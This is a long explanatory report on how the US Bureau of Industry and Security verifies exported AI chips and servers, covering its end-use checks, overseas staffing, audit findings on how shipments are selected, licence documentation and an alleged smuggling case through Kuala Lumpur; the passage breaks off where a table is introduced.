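# End-use checks and post-shipment verification of exported AI chips

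## End-use checks and the export rules behind them

An end-use check is a visit by a US official to a foreign company involved in an export of controlled goods. The official checks whether the company is genuine, or whether goods already sent to it are where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses controlled exports and enforces the rules on them, runs these checks for goods that have both civilian and military uses. These goods include AI chips, also called AI accelerators, which are processors built for training and running AI models. The chips are usually shipped inside servers that hold several of them, often eight, so an officer who checks on them is in practice looking at servers in a data centre.

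An officer checking a shipment of AI servers must establish four things. The buyer must be a working business with a plausible need for the hardware. The servers must have arrived at the declared address, and they must still be there on the day of the visit, which may be months after delivery. The declared user must also be the one using them. A failure on any of these points may indicate diversion, meaning the movement of goods to a user, place or use other than the one declared and allowed. Who is using the servers is probably the hardest point to verify by inspection, since a server can be at the declared address while a customer in another country rents its computing power over a network.

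### The two kinds of check

BIS distinguishes end-use checks by when they happen. A pre-license check takes place before BIS decides on a license application, to establish that the companies due to receive the goods are genuine. A post-shipment verification takes place after export, to confirm that the right party received the goods lawfully and uses them as declared.

Under the definitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*, a pre-license check requires a licence application, but a post-shipment verification can follow an export made under a licence, under a licence exception (a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions), or with no licence required. This difference matters a good deal for AI chips.

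The authority for both comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which empowers the Commerce Department to "conduct prelicense inspections and post-shipment verifications" (50 U.S.C. § 4820(a)(7)). The same list of powers includes investigating abroad, seizing goods and making arrests. BIS also cites section 734.11 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting, re-exporting and transferring goods with both civilian and military uses.

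The older statute was narrower. As printed in the U.S. Code (2017), it allowed Commerce officials to carry out post-shipment verifications abroad "of items licensed for export", a phrase that does not appear in the 2018 provision. Read literally, the old text gave no express authority to verify servers exported without a licence, which have made up a large part of the AI server trade for most of the period since 2022. US law can only authorise the officer to make the visit, and getting into the country and the building depends on the host government and the company.

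### Who takes part

A chip designer such as Nvidia sells its accelerators to a server maker, which builds them into servers. The exporter, which may be the server maker or a separate company, sends the servers abroad and has to work out whether the shipment needs a licence. A reseller buys servers to sell them on. The paperwork names one or more consignees. An intermediate consignee, typically a freight forwarder, handles the servers on the way, and the ultimate consignee receives them. The end user is the party that will use them.

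One company can fill several of these roles. A data-centre operator that orders servers for its own halls is the buyer, ultimate consignee and end user, so an officer has only one address to visit. In a longer chain, a reseller in one country may buy for an operator in a second, while a forwarder in a third holds the crates for a few weeks. At each hand-over, the goods can stop matching the documents.

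The rules still apply after goods leave the United States. A re-export, which moves goods from one foreign country to another, may need its own licence, as may an in-country transfer, which changes the end user or end use within a single country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS has kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced computing items. A server shipped directly from an Asian factory to an Asian data centre can therefore fall within a US officer's remit, just like one shipped from California.

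A government analyst in the United States, called an export compliance specialist, selects shipments for checks and records the results. Export control officers, who are BIS special agents stationed at US missions abroad, make the visits. BIS has eleven of these officer positions, each covering a region. The Singapore office, for example, also covers Malaysia and Australia. The officers hold limited appointments in the Foreign Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's overseas trade arm. Besides the checks, they do outreach to local businesses and act as liaisons with foreign governments.

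### When an AI chip needs a licence

BIS can make a pre-license check only if someone has to apply for a license. Whether AI chip exports require one has changed repeatedly since 2022.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips and, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), computers that contain them, so they also applied to AI servers. The licence requirement applied to exports to China, so a Chinese company could still order through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia.

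BIS dealt with that gap a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a rule, effective 17 November 2023, that kept the China-wide requirement and added a worldwide one based on where a buyer is headquartered. It covers any buyer that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS also began requiring licences for shipments to a wider set of destinations, including the Gulf states but not Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. A buyer in those four countries without a Chinese parent could still receive AI servers without a licence.

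In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended the licence requirement for the most capable chips to every destination in the world, with exceptions for particular countries and end users. Where no exception applied, officers could have vetted buyers in almost any country before shipment. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half.

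The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviews applications to send Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau. On 15 January 2026, these applications moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. Exporters still needed a licence, but end-use checks became more valuable because an officer's findings could now decide an application. BIS has little reason to check a buyer when it expects to refuse the licence. It expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies operating outside China, so a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia faced a stricter policy than the same firm's data centre in China.

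The unenforced Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about the headquarters test for the most capable chips. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved that test into the same part of the regulations as the new worldwide licence requirement. When it then suspended the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the headquarters test was suspended too. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026), dated 31 May, states that it was not, and that sales to the overseas arms of Chinese companies had needed a licence all along. Some sellers may well have assumed otherwise in the intervening year. Crowell & Moring (2026), another law firm, advised companies worried about past shipments to consider whether they could disclose them voluntarily. BIS said that "until further notice" it would not require genuine data-centre operators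 to switch off hardware they already had.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these five countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can designate more. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the new country requirement, provided BIS receives certain reports.

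The original uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence (AI)", a change that follows Executive Order 14434. The term "advanced SI semiconductors" refers to the same AI chips.

The other half of the rule concerns who uses the hardware. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, if an officer found the declared operator running the declared servers, renting them to a company in Shenzhen was not in itself a violation. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

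BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H200 has a total processing performance of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The requirement also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

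Counting servers cannot show whether an operator has crossed that line. An officer would need to know who the customers are, who owns them and how much capacity each one uses. According to the rule's summary, data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must scrutinise customers through "robust due diligence". The summary does not mention inspections by officials.

### Servers that officers could check only after they had left

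The table applies these rules to a shipment of top-end AI servers to Malaysia for a buyer that is not on any US restricted-party list. A pre-license check was possible only where the entry is "yes", meaning that the shipment required a license.

| Period | Buyer with a Chinese parent | Malaysian-owned buyer | US-owned buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to 16 November 2023 | No licence | No licence | No licence |
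| 17 November 2023 to January 2025 | Yes | No licence | No licence |
| January 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Yes | On paper only; BIS never enforced it | On paper only; BIS never enforced it |
| From 19 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No licence, if the required reports reach BIS |

Until late 2026, BIS could send an officer to a Malaysian-owned buyer only once the servers were on their way or installed. If a check at that stage finds a problem, it can still lead to penalties or closer scrutiny of the buyer's next order, but the hardware is already abroad. The 2018 act also lets BIS detain goods before shipment if it believes someone is about to export them in violation of the rules. But BIS needed grounds for that belief, and no licence application required the buyer to provide information in advance.

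The headquarters test made the difficulty worse. From November 2023 the need for a licence depended on who ultimately owned the buyer, which the exporter had to determine largely from what the buyer chose to disclose. An honest subsidiary of a Chinese company would declare its parent and have to apply for a licence, which BIS would refuse by default, while a front company would declare no Chinese parent and could buy without a licence. Front companies, the buyers that most needed a visit before shipment, were therefore the least likely to get one. Even a visit might not have prevented resale, because a real business with a real data centre can pass a pre-license check and sell the servers on afterwards.

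The November rule closes much of this gap for the five countries, but only for new shipments. Earlier shipments and deliveries to US-owned companies there are still left to post-shipment verification. So are shipments to the many countries, including Japan and Germany, where a buyer still needs no licence unless it has a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Checks in Brazil are also harder to arrange because BIS lists it among the countries that no export control office covers. An officer posted elsewhere would have to travel there, or BIS would have to find someone else to make the visit.

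## How many checks are made and how shipments are chosen

BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year, across every kind of good it controls. Fiscal year 2023 began on 1 October 2022, six days before BIS issued the first AI chip controls, so it nearly matches the first year in which an officer might have looked for a diverted AI server. The number and location of checks depend on a small group of export control officers abroad and a small group of export compliance specialists who choose the shipments.

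### Where the officers are

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has officer posts in nine cities, with two officers each in Beijing and Frankfurt and one in each of the others. A tenth post, in Ottawa, has an export control analyst instead of an officer. The last column of the table gives the countries BIS lists under each office on its website.

| Post | Officer positions | Countries listed under the office |
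|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Frankfurt | 2 | EU member states, Switzerland |
| Dubai | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| Helsinki | 1 | None |
| Taipei | 1 | None |
| Ottawa | Analyst only | None |

The officers may cover more countries than these lists show, since the lists are an index to advice on each country's own trade controls. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, a think-tank paper arguing for a larger BIS budget, one officer covers all of South-East Asia and Australia. If that is right, the officer in Singapore covers every country that the November 2026 rule singled out for diversion risk except Brazil.

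For countries outside the officers' regions, BIS uses its Sentinel programme, in which two special agents based in the United States travel abroad to make checks. BIS described the programme in a March 2026 letter included in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks relating to Russia and Belarus. The number of Sentinel trips depends on how much money BIS has for them.

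According to the letter, BIS opened three of its ten locations in 2022. These were probably Helsinki, Taipei and Ottawa, the only posts with no country entries on the website.

### Eleven posts or 25

The head of BIS later said, in prepared testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, that the President's budget for fiscal 2027 would allow BIS to increase "enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The figure of 25 is more than twice the eleven positions on the BIS website.

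Most likely, the 25 are posts with funding and the eleven are posts that existed before Congress provided more money. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted 12 officers overseas, including Ottawa, and asked for 18 more, which would bring the total to 30. Kessler gave Congress the same numbers that June, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

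BIS had asked for $303 million in total, an increase of $112 million. Congress gave it $235 million, $44 million more than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. President Trump signed the spending act on 23 January 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). BIS's enforcement arm had 247 positions in fiscal 2024, and Kessler puts the number at 299 for fiscal 2026. If 13 of the 52 additional positions were overseas, the total abroad would rise from 12 to 25.

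Kessler did not break the figure down, so this is an inference. It fits the rest of his testimony, where the other starting figures for the enforcement arm are also for fiscal 2026. It also fits the inspector general's remark in May that Congress had recently provided money specifically to hire export control officers. "Enforcement officials" could include a few analysts, although *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), an account of the request by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes all 25 as export control officers.

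BIS has to recruit an agent and place that person at a mission abroad before a funded post produces any visits, and Kessler did not say how many of the 25 posts were filled. *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions, about 9 percent, were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. The vacancy rate is probably higher among posts that Congress funded only in January 2026. The number of officers working abroad in late 2026 is therefore likely to be between 11 and 25.

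The increase to 65 is still a proposal. The House committee's bill would give BIS the full $450 million it requested (House Appropriations Committee, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*), while the Senate committee's version would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). Congress has passed a stopgap measure that runs to 11 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Such measures generally hold agencies near the previous year's spending, which leaves little room for new posts.

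### How many checks the officers make

The number of end-use checks rose over the past decade and then levelled off. GAO reported 1,033 checks in fiscal 2013 and 1,509 in fiscal 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported just over 1,440 in fiscal 2024, in 60 countries. Over the same period, BIS took on the AI chip controls and many new restrictions on Russia.

If the eleven officers had made every check in fiscal 2022 and 2023, each would have made about 136 a year, or between two and three a week. The true average is somewhat lower, because the Sentinel agents and other US officials made some of the checks. Dividing the total equally among the officers and the two Sentinel agents gives 115 each a year. Officers also have to travel, write up each visit and carry out other duties. At 136 visits a year, the Singapore officer would have to cover all controlled goods across South-East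 Asia and Australia with fewer visits than there are servers in many individual AI data centres.

The number of checks would rise roughly in proportion to the number of officers. At the same pace, 25 officers could make about 3,400 checks a year and 65 could make about 8,800. This assumes the specialists could find enough shipments worth checking and host governments would let the officers in.

BIS also needs these visits for priorities other than AI chips. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 676 of the 2,988 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus. These checks rose from 174 in fiscal 2022 to 502 in fiscal 2023, about a third of that year's total. BIS had good reason to pursue parts for Russian weapons, but the increase came in the first year of the AI chip controls.

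The best yearly figures are for China and Hong Kong. They come from a second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts*, published in June 2026. They cover only post-shipment verifications, not pre-license checks. The last column is the number of exports divided by the number of verifications.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications selected | Share of exports | Odds of selection |
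|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.0054% | 1 in 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.0041% | 1 in 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.0031% | 1 in 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 0.0125% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 0.0097% | 1 in 10,300 |

Specialists selected 642 checks, and at least 23 of them never took place. Both audits describe coverage as "less than 1 percent" of exports, which is accurate but suggests far more coverage than there was. For China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, the rate was about 0.01 percent.

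The number of verifications nearly quadrupled between fiscal 2022 and 2023, then fell by about a quarter. Staffing probably doesn't fully explain these changes. BIS has told auditors that the number of checks also depends on officers' access, which can change much faster than the number of posts. In fiscal 2024, the 174 verifications came to 58 for each of the three officer positions in Beijing and Hong Kong, well below the worldwide average of all checks per officer. The comparison is rough because those officers also made pre-license checks and were responsible for other countries.

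### A fair denominator for AI chips

BIS objects to measuring its checks against total exports. In its letter to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, it argued that the vast majority of US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as agricultural goods, pose too little risk to justify a visit. The inspector general kept the comparison in the report and replied that the existence of low-risk exports does not reduce the need for a better way to find high-risk ones.

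BIS is right about risk. Soybeans don't warrant an officer's visit, so a measure that counts soybean shipments as missed opportunities is of little use for assessing checks on AI servers. The jurisdictional objection is weaker, because the EAR apply to most commercial goods leaving the United States, including those that need no licence. BIS could therefore check many more of these goods than it would want to.

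For AI chips, however, total US exports are also too small a denominator. They normally leave out servers shipped straight from an Asian factory to an Asian data centre, even though these can fall within BIS's remit. A fair count would include these shipments and exclude almost all other US exports.

Shipments are an awkward unit for counting checks, because an officer visits a site. Suppose a data centre receives 1,000 AI chips in 125 eight-chip servers, which arrive in 25 shipments. BIS selects one shipment for verification, and the officer who visits examines 25 of the servers. BIS has then checked 4 percent of the shipments, 20 percent of the servers and 100 percent of the sites. All three figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of how closely BIS is watching that buyer.

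The most informative measure would probably be the share of exported AI chips that an officer has examined within the past year, reported separately for countries with a high risk of diversion. Counting chips would give a large data centre more weight than an office with one server. The time limit is necessary because servers can be moved after a visit. A simpler measure would be the share of large sites visited, such as those with more than 95 eight-chip servers, which is about the size at which the November 2026 rule can apply.

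By either measure, coverage could be much better than the table suggests, because AI servers are expensive and tend to be concentrated in a few buildings. If the Singapore officer devoted half of a 136-visit year to AI data centres, those 68 visits would be enough to make real progress through the region's large sites. Coverage could also be poor if officers spend most of their time on other goods. Neither audit separates AI servers from other exports, so the rate cannot be calculated from the published figures. To calculate it, BIS would need delivery records from chip designers and server makers for shipments that start outside the United States. The licence applications now required for the five countries should provide some of this information.

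### How specialists choose a shipment

BIS sets out what specialists should look for each year in a strategy document, the End-Use Monitoring Targeting Priorities and Guidelines. The priorities are high-risk goods with military uses, emerging technologies and regions of strategic concern. Advanced AI chips seem to meet at least the first two criteria. Specialists search shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for shipments, buyers or destinations that fit these priorities, and propose checks for a supervisor to approve. Other offices in the same part of BIS also pass on the names of companies flagged in intelligence reports.

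Once a supervisor approves a check, the specialist asks the exporter for its paperwork. This may include the licence with its conditions, the air waybill or bill of lading, the invoice, the purchase order and, if possible, photographs of the goods. The guidelines do not require these documents. The specialist then notifies the officer, who arranges the visit with the embassy and the host government.

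Together, specialists search millions of shipping records, mostly by hand, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. They run filtered queries in several systems, go through the results in spreadsheets and compare the data themselves. One senior BIS official likened the task to "finding a needle in a haystack". The systems cannot pick out shipments using risk alerts or known warning signs. Some new specialists lack the clearance to query certain databases, so they work from spreadsheets that more experienced colleagues prepare.

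BIS records its checks in a system that was originally a tool for tracking investigations. The system cannot merge data from several sources or import a shipment from an export database, so specialists enter the details by hand. The Heritage Foundation dates some of BIS's systems to 2006 and 2008.

A front company buying AI servers may be especially hard to spot this way, because each record may look normal on its own. A specialist might have to notice that the buyer is a new company, that it ordered through a reseller in another country, and that the delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder. Those facts could easily be in different databases. If the servers came directly from an Asian factory and needed no licence, the specialist might find no US record of them and would have to rely on a tip, an intelligence report or information from the manufacturer.

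### What the auditors found about selection

The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who select the checks and concluded that most did not know about the targeting guidelines or did not use them. The interview answers support this somewhat less firmly, because a majority did not indicate whether they used the guidelines and only one said they were unfamiliar with them. Some specialists may have followed the priorities without naming the document. Even so, it is not a good sign that most of them did not mention the main document on how to choose checks.

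Each specialist also searched a different period. One looked at transactions from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. The guidelines set no time frame. A specialist who looks back only a year will miss an AI server that went to Malaysia in 2023, but searching five years leaves many more records to review, and the specialist may reach a recent delivery too late.

None of the eight specialists made a risk assessment for the region they covered. An assessment might have helped the specialist for South-East Asia decide how much of the year's effort to spend on AI servers and which kinds of buyer to examine first. Some specialists looked into the parties' past violations and trading history, while others did not mention doing so consistently. The specialists kept no records of how they chose shipments, so nobody can see which ones they considered and passed over.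 Supervisors said they reviewed the entries for accuracy but did not mention checking the selections against the guidelines.

BIS emailed the specialists some policy updates, including changes connected with the October 2022 AI chip controls, and handed out others as printed lists of product codes. The specialists had to keep track of the updates themselves because BIS had no single set of procedures covering the whole process.

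The inspector general had also found in a 2020 audit that specialists used different methods to select checks. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced explained how to enter data in the case system and gave little help with choosing a shipment.

The 2026 audit is limited as evidence about AI chips because it concerned Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and BIS may have improved its methods since. But the weaknesses were in the guidelines, the databases and the supervision, and there is no obvious reason they wouldn't have affected a search for AI servers too.

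BIS defends its selections by their results. Of its 676 Russia-related checks, 132, or almost 20 percent, ended without a favorable rating, which BIS says shows that the checks were effective. Only 38 of the 132, or 5.6 percent of all the checks, turned up signs of a violation. Officers could not complete the other 94. An incomplete check can be a valuable warning, since a buyer that cannot be found may be a front company, but it can also reflect a refused visit. The larger problem is that BIS has nothing to compare the 20 percent with. Unless it also checks some shipments at random, it cannot tell whether its specialists choose better than chance would.

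BIS has agreed to define a selection method, require specialists to document their reasoning and train them in the new procedures. It also agreed to build a systematic process with warning signs and trend reports. It rejected a proposed study of what automation would cost, saying it was already working on automated tools, subject to funding. According to Sheppard Mullin, the fiscal 2027 request includes 57 more analysts for the Office of Enforcement Analysis, where the specialists work. Even if only some of them selected checks, that would be a large addition to a group of eight.

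### The dispute over a target number

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also recommended that BIS determine how many high-risk shipments it should check each year. BIS refused, saying that the right level depends on the administration's priorities and on officers' access, and that an "arbitrary number" would encourage staff to rush visits to meet it.

This concern is partly valid. An officer under pressure to reach a yearly total would have an incentive to visit five small distributors rather than spend a week in one large data centre, even though the data centre may hold far more chips. But the recommendation was to assess how many checks would be enough, which need not lead to a quota for individual officers. The inspector general pointed out that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan, and asked it to reconsider. A target based on the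 share of chips or large sites examined would also remove much of the incentive to choose easy visits.

The disagreement matters for the budget because, without an estimate of how many checks it needs, BIS has no firm basis for saying how many officers it needs. GAO found that BIS last did bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016 and could not confirm that it had used the results after fiscal 2017. BIS told GAO that unpredictable funding discouraged it from planning beyond the annual request, and it supplied no analysis showing how it chose the number of positions in those requests. In June 2025, the Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to produce a long-term workforce plan. BIS was asking Congress for 30 overseas officers that month and for 65 a year later.

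## Checking the buyer before a licence is granted

Before BIS grants a licence, it can send an officer to visit the buyer or rely on documents from the buyer, the exporter or a foreign government. A visit usually gives better evidence. But BIS receives tens of thousands of licence applications a year and makes only about 1,500 end-use checks, some of them after shipment, so it decides most applications from documents.

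### From the application to the visit

The exporter applies online and must give the name and address of every party to the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR on licence applications, requires this before the goods are loaded onto a ship or aircraft, so BIS learns of the order while it can still stop the shipment.

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy review applications alongside BIS. Any of the agencies can ask for a pre-license check if it doubts who the buyer is or whether the buyer can be trusted with the goods. Section 750.4 of the EAR pauses the processing deadline during the check, so a visit does not cause BIS to miss it. The exporter still has to wait, and on an order worth tens of millions of dollars, that delay gives everyone involved in the sale a reason to prefer that no check takes place.

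### What the officer looks for

At the buyer's address, an officer would expect to find the company's name in the building directory, people at work, and a manager who can explain the order. The officer would ask what the company does, who its customers are, and why it needs the number of servers it ordered. A reseller may answer the first two questions well but not the third, in which case the officer also needs to visit the reseller's customer.

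Ownership is harder to judge from a visit. A company registry lists direct shareholders, who may be nominees, and the ultimate parent may be several layers up. An analyst in Washington with access to corporate records can probably trace ownership better than an officer visiting the buyer.

Electricity is a particularly good test for AI servers. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 100 such servers need about a megawatt, plus more for cooling. At four servers to a rack, they fill 25 racks. An ordinary office floor cannot power or cool that much equipment. An officer can compare the order with the site's electricity contract, transformers, cooling plant and empty racks, most of which are difficult to fake.

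The test works less well on a site still under construction. Operators often order servers before the hall is ready, so the officer may see a bare building and have to rely on a lease or a grid connection agreement, both of which a dishonest buyer can forge. In the case against a co-founder of the US server maker Super Micro, the Department of Justice alleges that the defendants and a South-East Asian company prepared false records to make the company appear to be the end user.

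### How the result affects the licence

The officer reports the findings, and the agencies weigh them with the rest of the application. BIS can approve the whole order, approve part of it or refuse it. If a buyer orders 100 servers but has power for only 40, BIS could license 40. It can also attach conditions to the licence or return the application without a decision.

The findings of a pre-license check may be out of date by the time the last servers ship. BIS licences are generally valid for four years, and an exporter can apply for as many servers as it reasonably expects to send in that time. A single visit could therefore be the only pre-license check for four years of deliveries. The exporter must promptly report any material change in the order or the facts, even after it has shipped part of the order, but a customer that plans to resell the servers is unlikely to tell the exporter.

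### Documents that replace a visit

For some licence applications, the exporter must obtain a signed statement about who will use the goods and how. The table lists the main requirements in part 748 as of May 2026.

| Goods and destination | Document |
|---|---|
| Computers that need a licence for mainland China, at any value | Chinese end-user statement |
| Other listed goods that need a licence for mainland China, if worth more than $50,000 in total | Chinese end-user statement |
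| Certain cameras that need a licence for mainland China, if worth more than $5,000 | Chinese end-user statement |
| Replacement parts for mainland China worth $75,000 or less, to service earlier exports | Form BIS-711 can replace the Chinese statement |
| Major defence equipment for countries other than China | Form BIS-711 |
| AI servers for countries other than China | None, unless BIS asks for one |

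An AI server is a computer, so an application to send even one to mainland China requires the Chinese statement. Exporters cannot split an order into several applications to stay below a threshold.

Some of the exceptions could apply to AI servers. The exporter needs no statement if the goods are for temporary exhibition, demonstration or testing, or if the buyer is a foreign government other than China's. BIS can also waive the requirement when the exporter cannot meet it for reasons beyond its control.

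#### The consignee and purchaser statement

The company buying the goods and the company receiving them declare on form BIS-711 what they will do with the goods. They can give the same information on company letterhead instead. If the buyer and recipient are separate companies, both must sign. Each signer must be an official who knows the facts personally, can bind the company and controls what happens to the goods. The official cannot delegate signing to an agent or to an employee whose position lacks that authority.

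The exporter can compare the form with the purchase order and what it knows of the customer, and an officer can visit the address. If neither does so, the form is an unverified statement from the buyer. It can also be several years old, because the exporter must file the first application within a year of the signature but can reuse the form for further applications for up to four years. The signer is supposed to send a new statement if the facts or the company's intentions change.

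A false statement can lead to administrative or criminal action. The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation, and a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. These penalties are serious for someone US authorities can arrest or whose assets they can reach. A signer who stays in another country mostly risks losing access to US goods, which does little to deter a front company set up to place one order.

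BIS-711 has only a small role in the AI chip trade because the rules require it mainly for defence equipment. But BIS can require it for any licence application, and the November 2026 rule gives the agency more occasions to do so.

#### The Chinese end-user statement

China's Ministry of Commerce issues the statement for goods going to the mainland. The importer signs and dates it, and an official in the ministry's export control division signs it and adds the ministry's seal. The statement names the importer, exporter and end user, and gives the end use, quantity and dollar value. It has no expiry date and remains valid until the full quantity has shipped.

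Unless BIS asks to see the statement with the application, an exporter can apply for and receive a licence without it. The exporter only has to obtain a copy before it ships the goods. The statement then plays no part in the licensing decision, although it may still help if something goes wrong later.

The ministry is well placed to know whether a Chinese company exists and what it does, but it is much less suitable as an independent check on whether that company will pass chips to the Chinese military. A US officer visiting the buyer to test the statement would need the same ministry's cooperation. Bureau of Industry and Security rules treat such documents as only one factor in a licence decision, which seems right.

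If the statement is false, the importer may face US penalties or trade restrictions, but the ministry official who signed it realistically faces no penalty. The exporter is liable if it knew the statement was false, because it must tell BIS what it knows about the end user even when that contradicts the statement.

Hong Kong is outside this system. Exporters must obtain a Hong Kong import licence, or proof that the importer needs none, for goods that BIS controls for certain reasons, such as national security or missile technology. BIS controls AI chips mainly for "regional stability", which is not one of those reasons, so the requirement probably does not cover most of them. Even where the requirement applies, BIS does not use the Hong Kong document to evaluate the application.

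### The exporter's own customer checks

Many sellers ask for their own end-user certificate, whether or not the sale needs a licence. If no licence is needed, the certificate may be the only vetting before shipment.

One prosecution gives an idea of how such a check works. The Department of Justice alleges that in April 2024 a man named English, claiming to represent a company in Thailand, tried to order 500 servers and signed a certificate naming it as the end user. Messages in the indictment indicate that he and two others wanted to send the goods to China through Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. In an earlier message, one of the men told the others that a supplier needed more details about their company, customers and revenue, which is much the same information an officer would ask for. The sale fell through, as had an attempt in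 October 2023, but it is not clear that the vetting was the reason.

The seller has an interest in believing the customer's answers, and it usually has no right to inspect the customer's premises unless the contract provides for it. This kind of vetting fails completely if the exporter is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the EarthMade case.

### The EarthMade case: 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur

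Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller in City of Industry, California, on 1 October 2026. He faces three counts of conspiracy, smuggling and money-laundering conspiracy over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). None of the allegations below has been proven in court.

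Prokerala's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) describes an order that Lui allegedly placed with a US manufacturer in January 2024 for 27 servers, at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Prosecutors say that he and others gave US manufacturers false documents naming end users and destinations that required no licence. The 27 servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. In March 2024, an alleged co-conspirator wrote to a Malaysian government official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

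If the paperwork named a Malaysian buyer without a Chinese parent, the order needed no licence at the time, so BIS had no reason to run a pre-license check. Only the manufacturer had to believe the false documents, and it was selling to a company in its own country. EarthMade then arranged the export, which made it responsible for checking the foreign customer, but prosecutors say it was deceiving everyone else.

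The manufacturer could still have asked for the data centre's address. If each held eight chips, the 27 servers would have needed roughly 270 kilowatts, and a Malaysian operator with that much capacity should have been easy to identify. The payments were another warning sign. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid EarthMade over $176 million from January to October 2024. A shipping company is an odd source of money for AI servers, but EarthMade's bank was better placed to notice this than the manufacturer.

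Lui faces up to 20 years in prison on each conspiracy count and 10 years for smuggling. The email to the Malaysian official came about two and a half years before his arrest. If the November 2026 rule had been in force, EarthMade would have had to name the Malaysian end user to BIS, and the officer in Singapore could have gone to look for it.

### The conditions for H200s going to China

Under the January 2026 rule, an application to send H200s or comparable chips to China gets case-by-case review only if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Asia have to pass through the United States first. The table shows who vouches for each condition and whether the rule requires a physical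 inspection.

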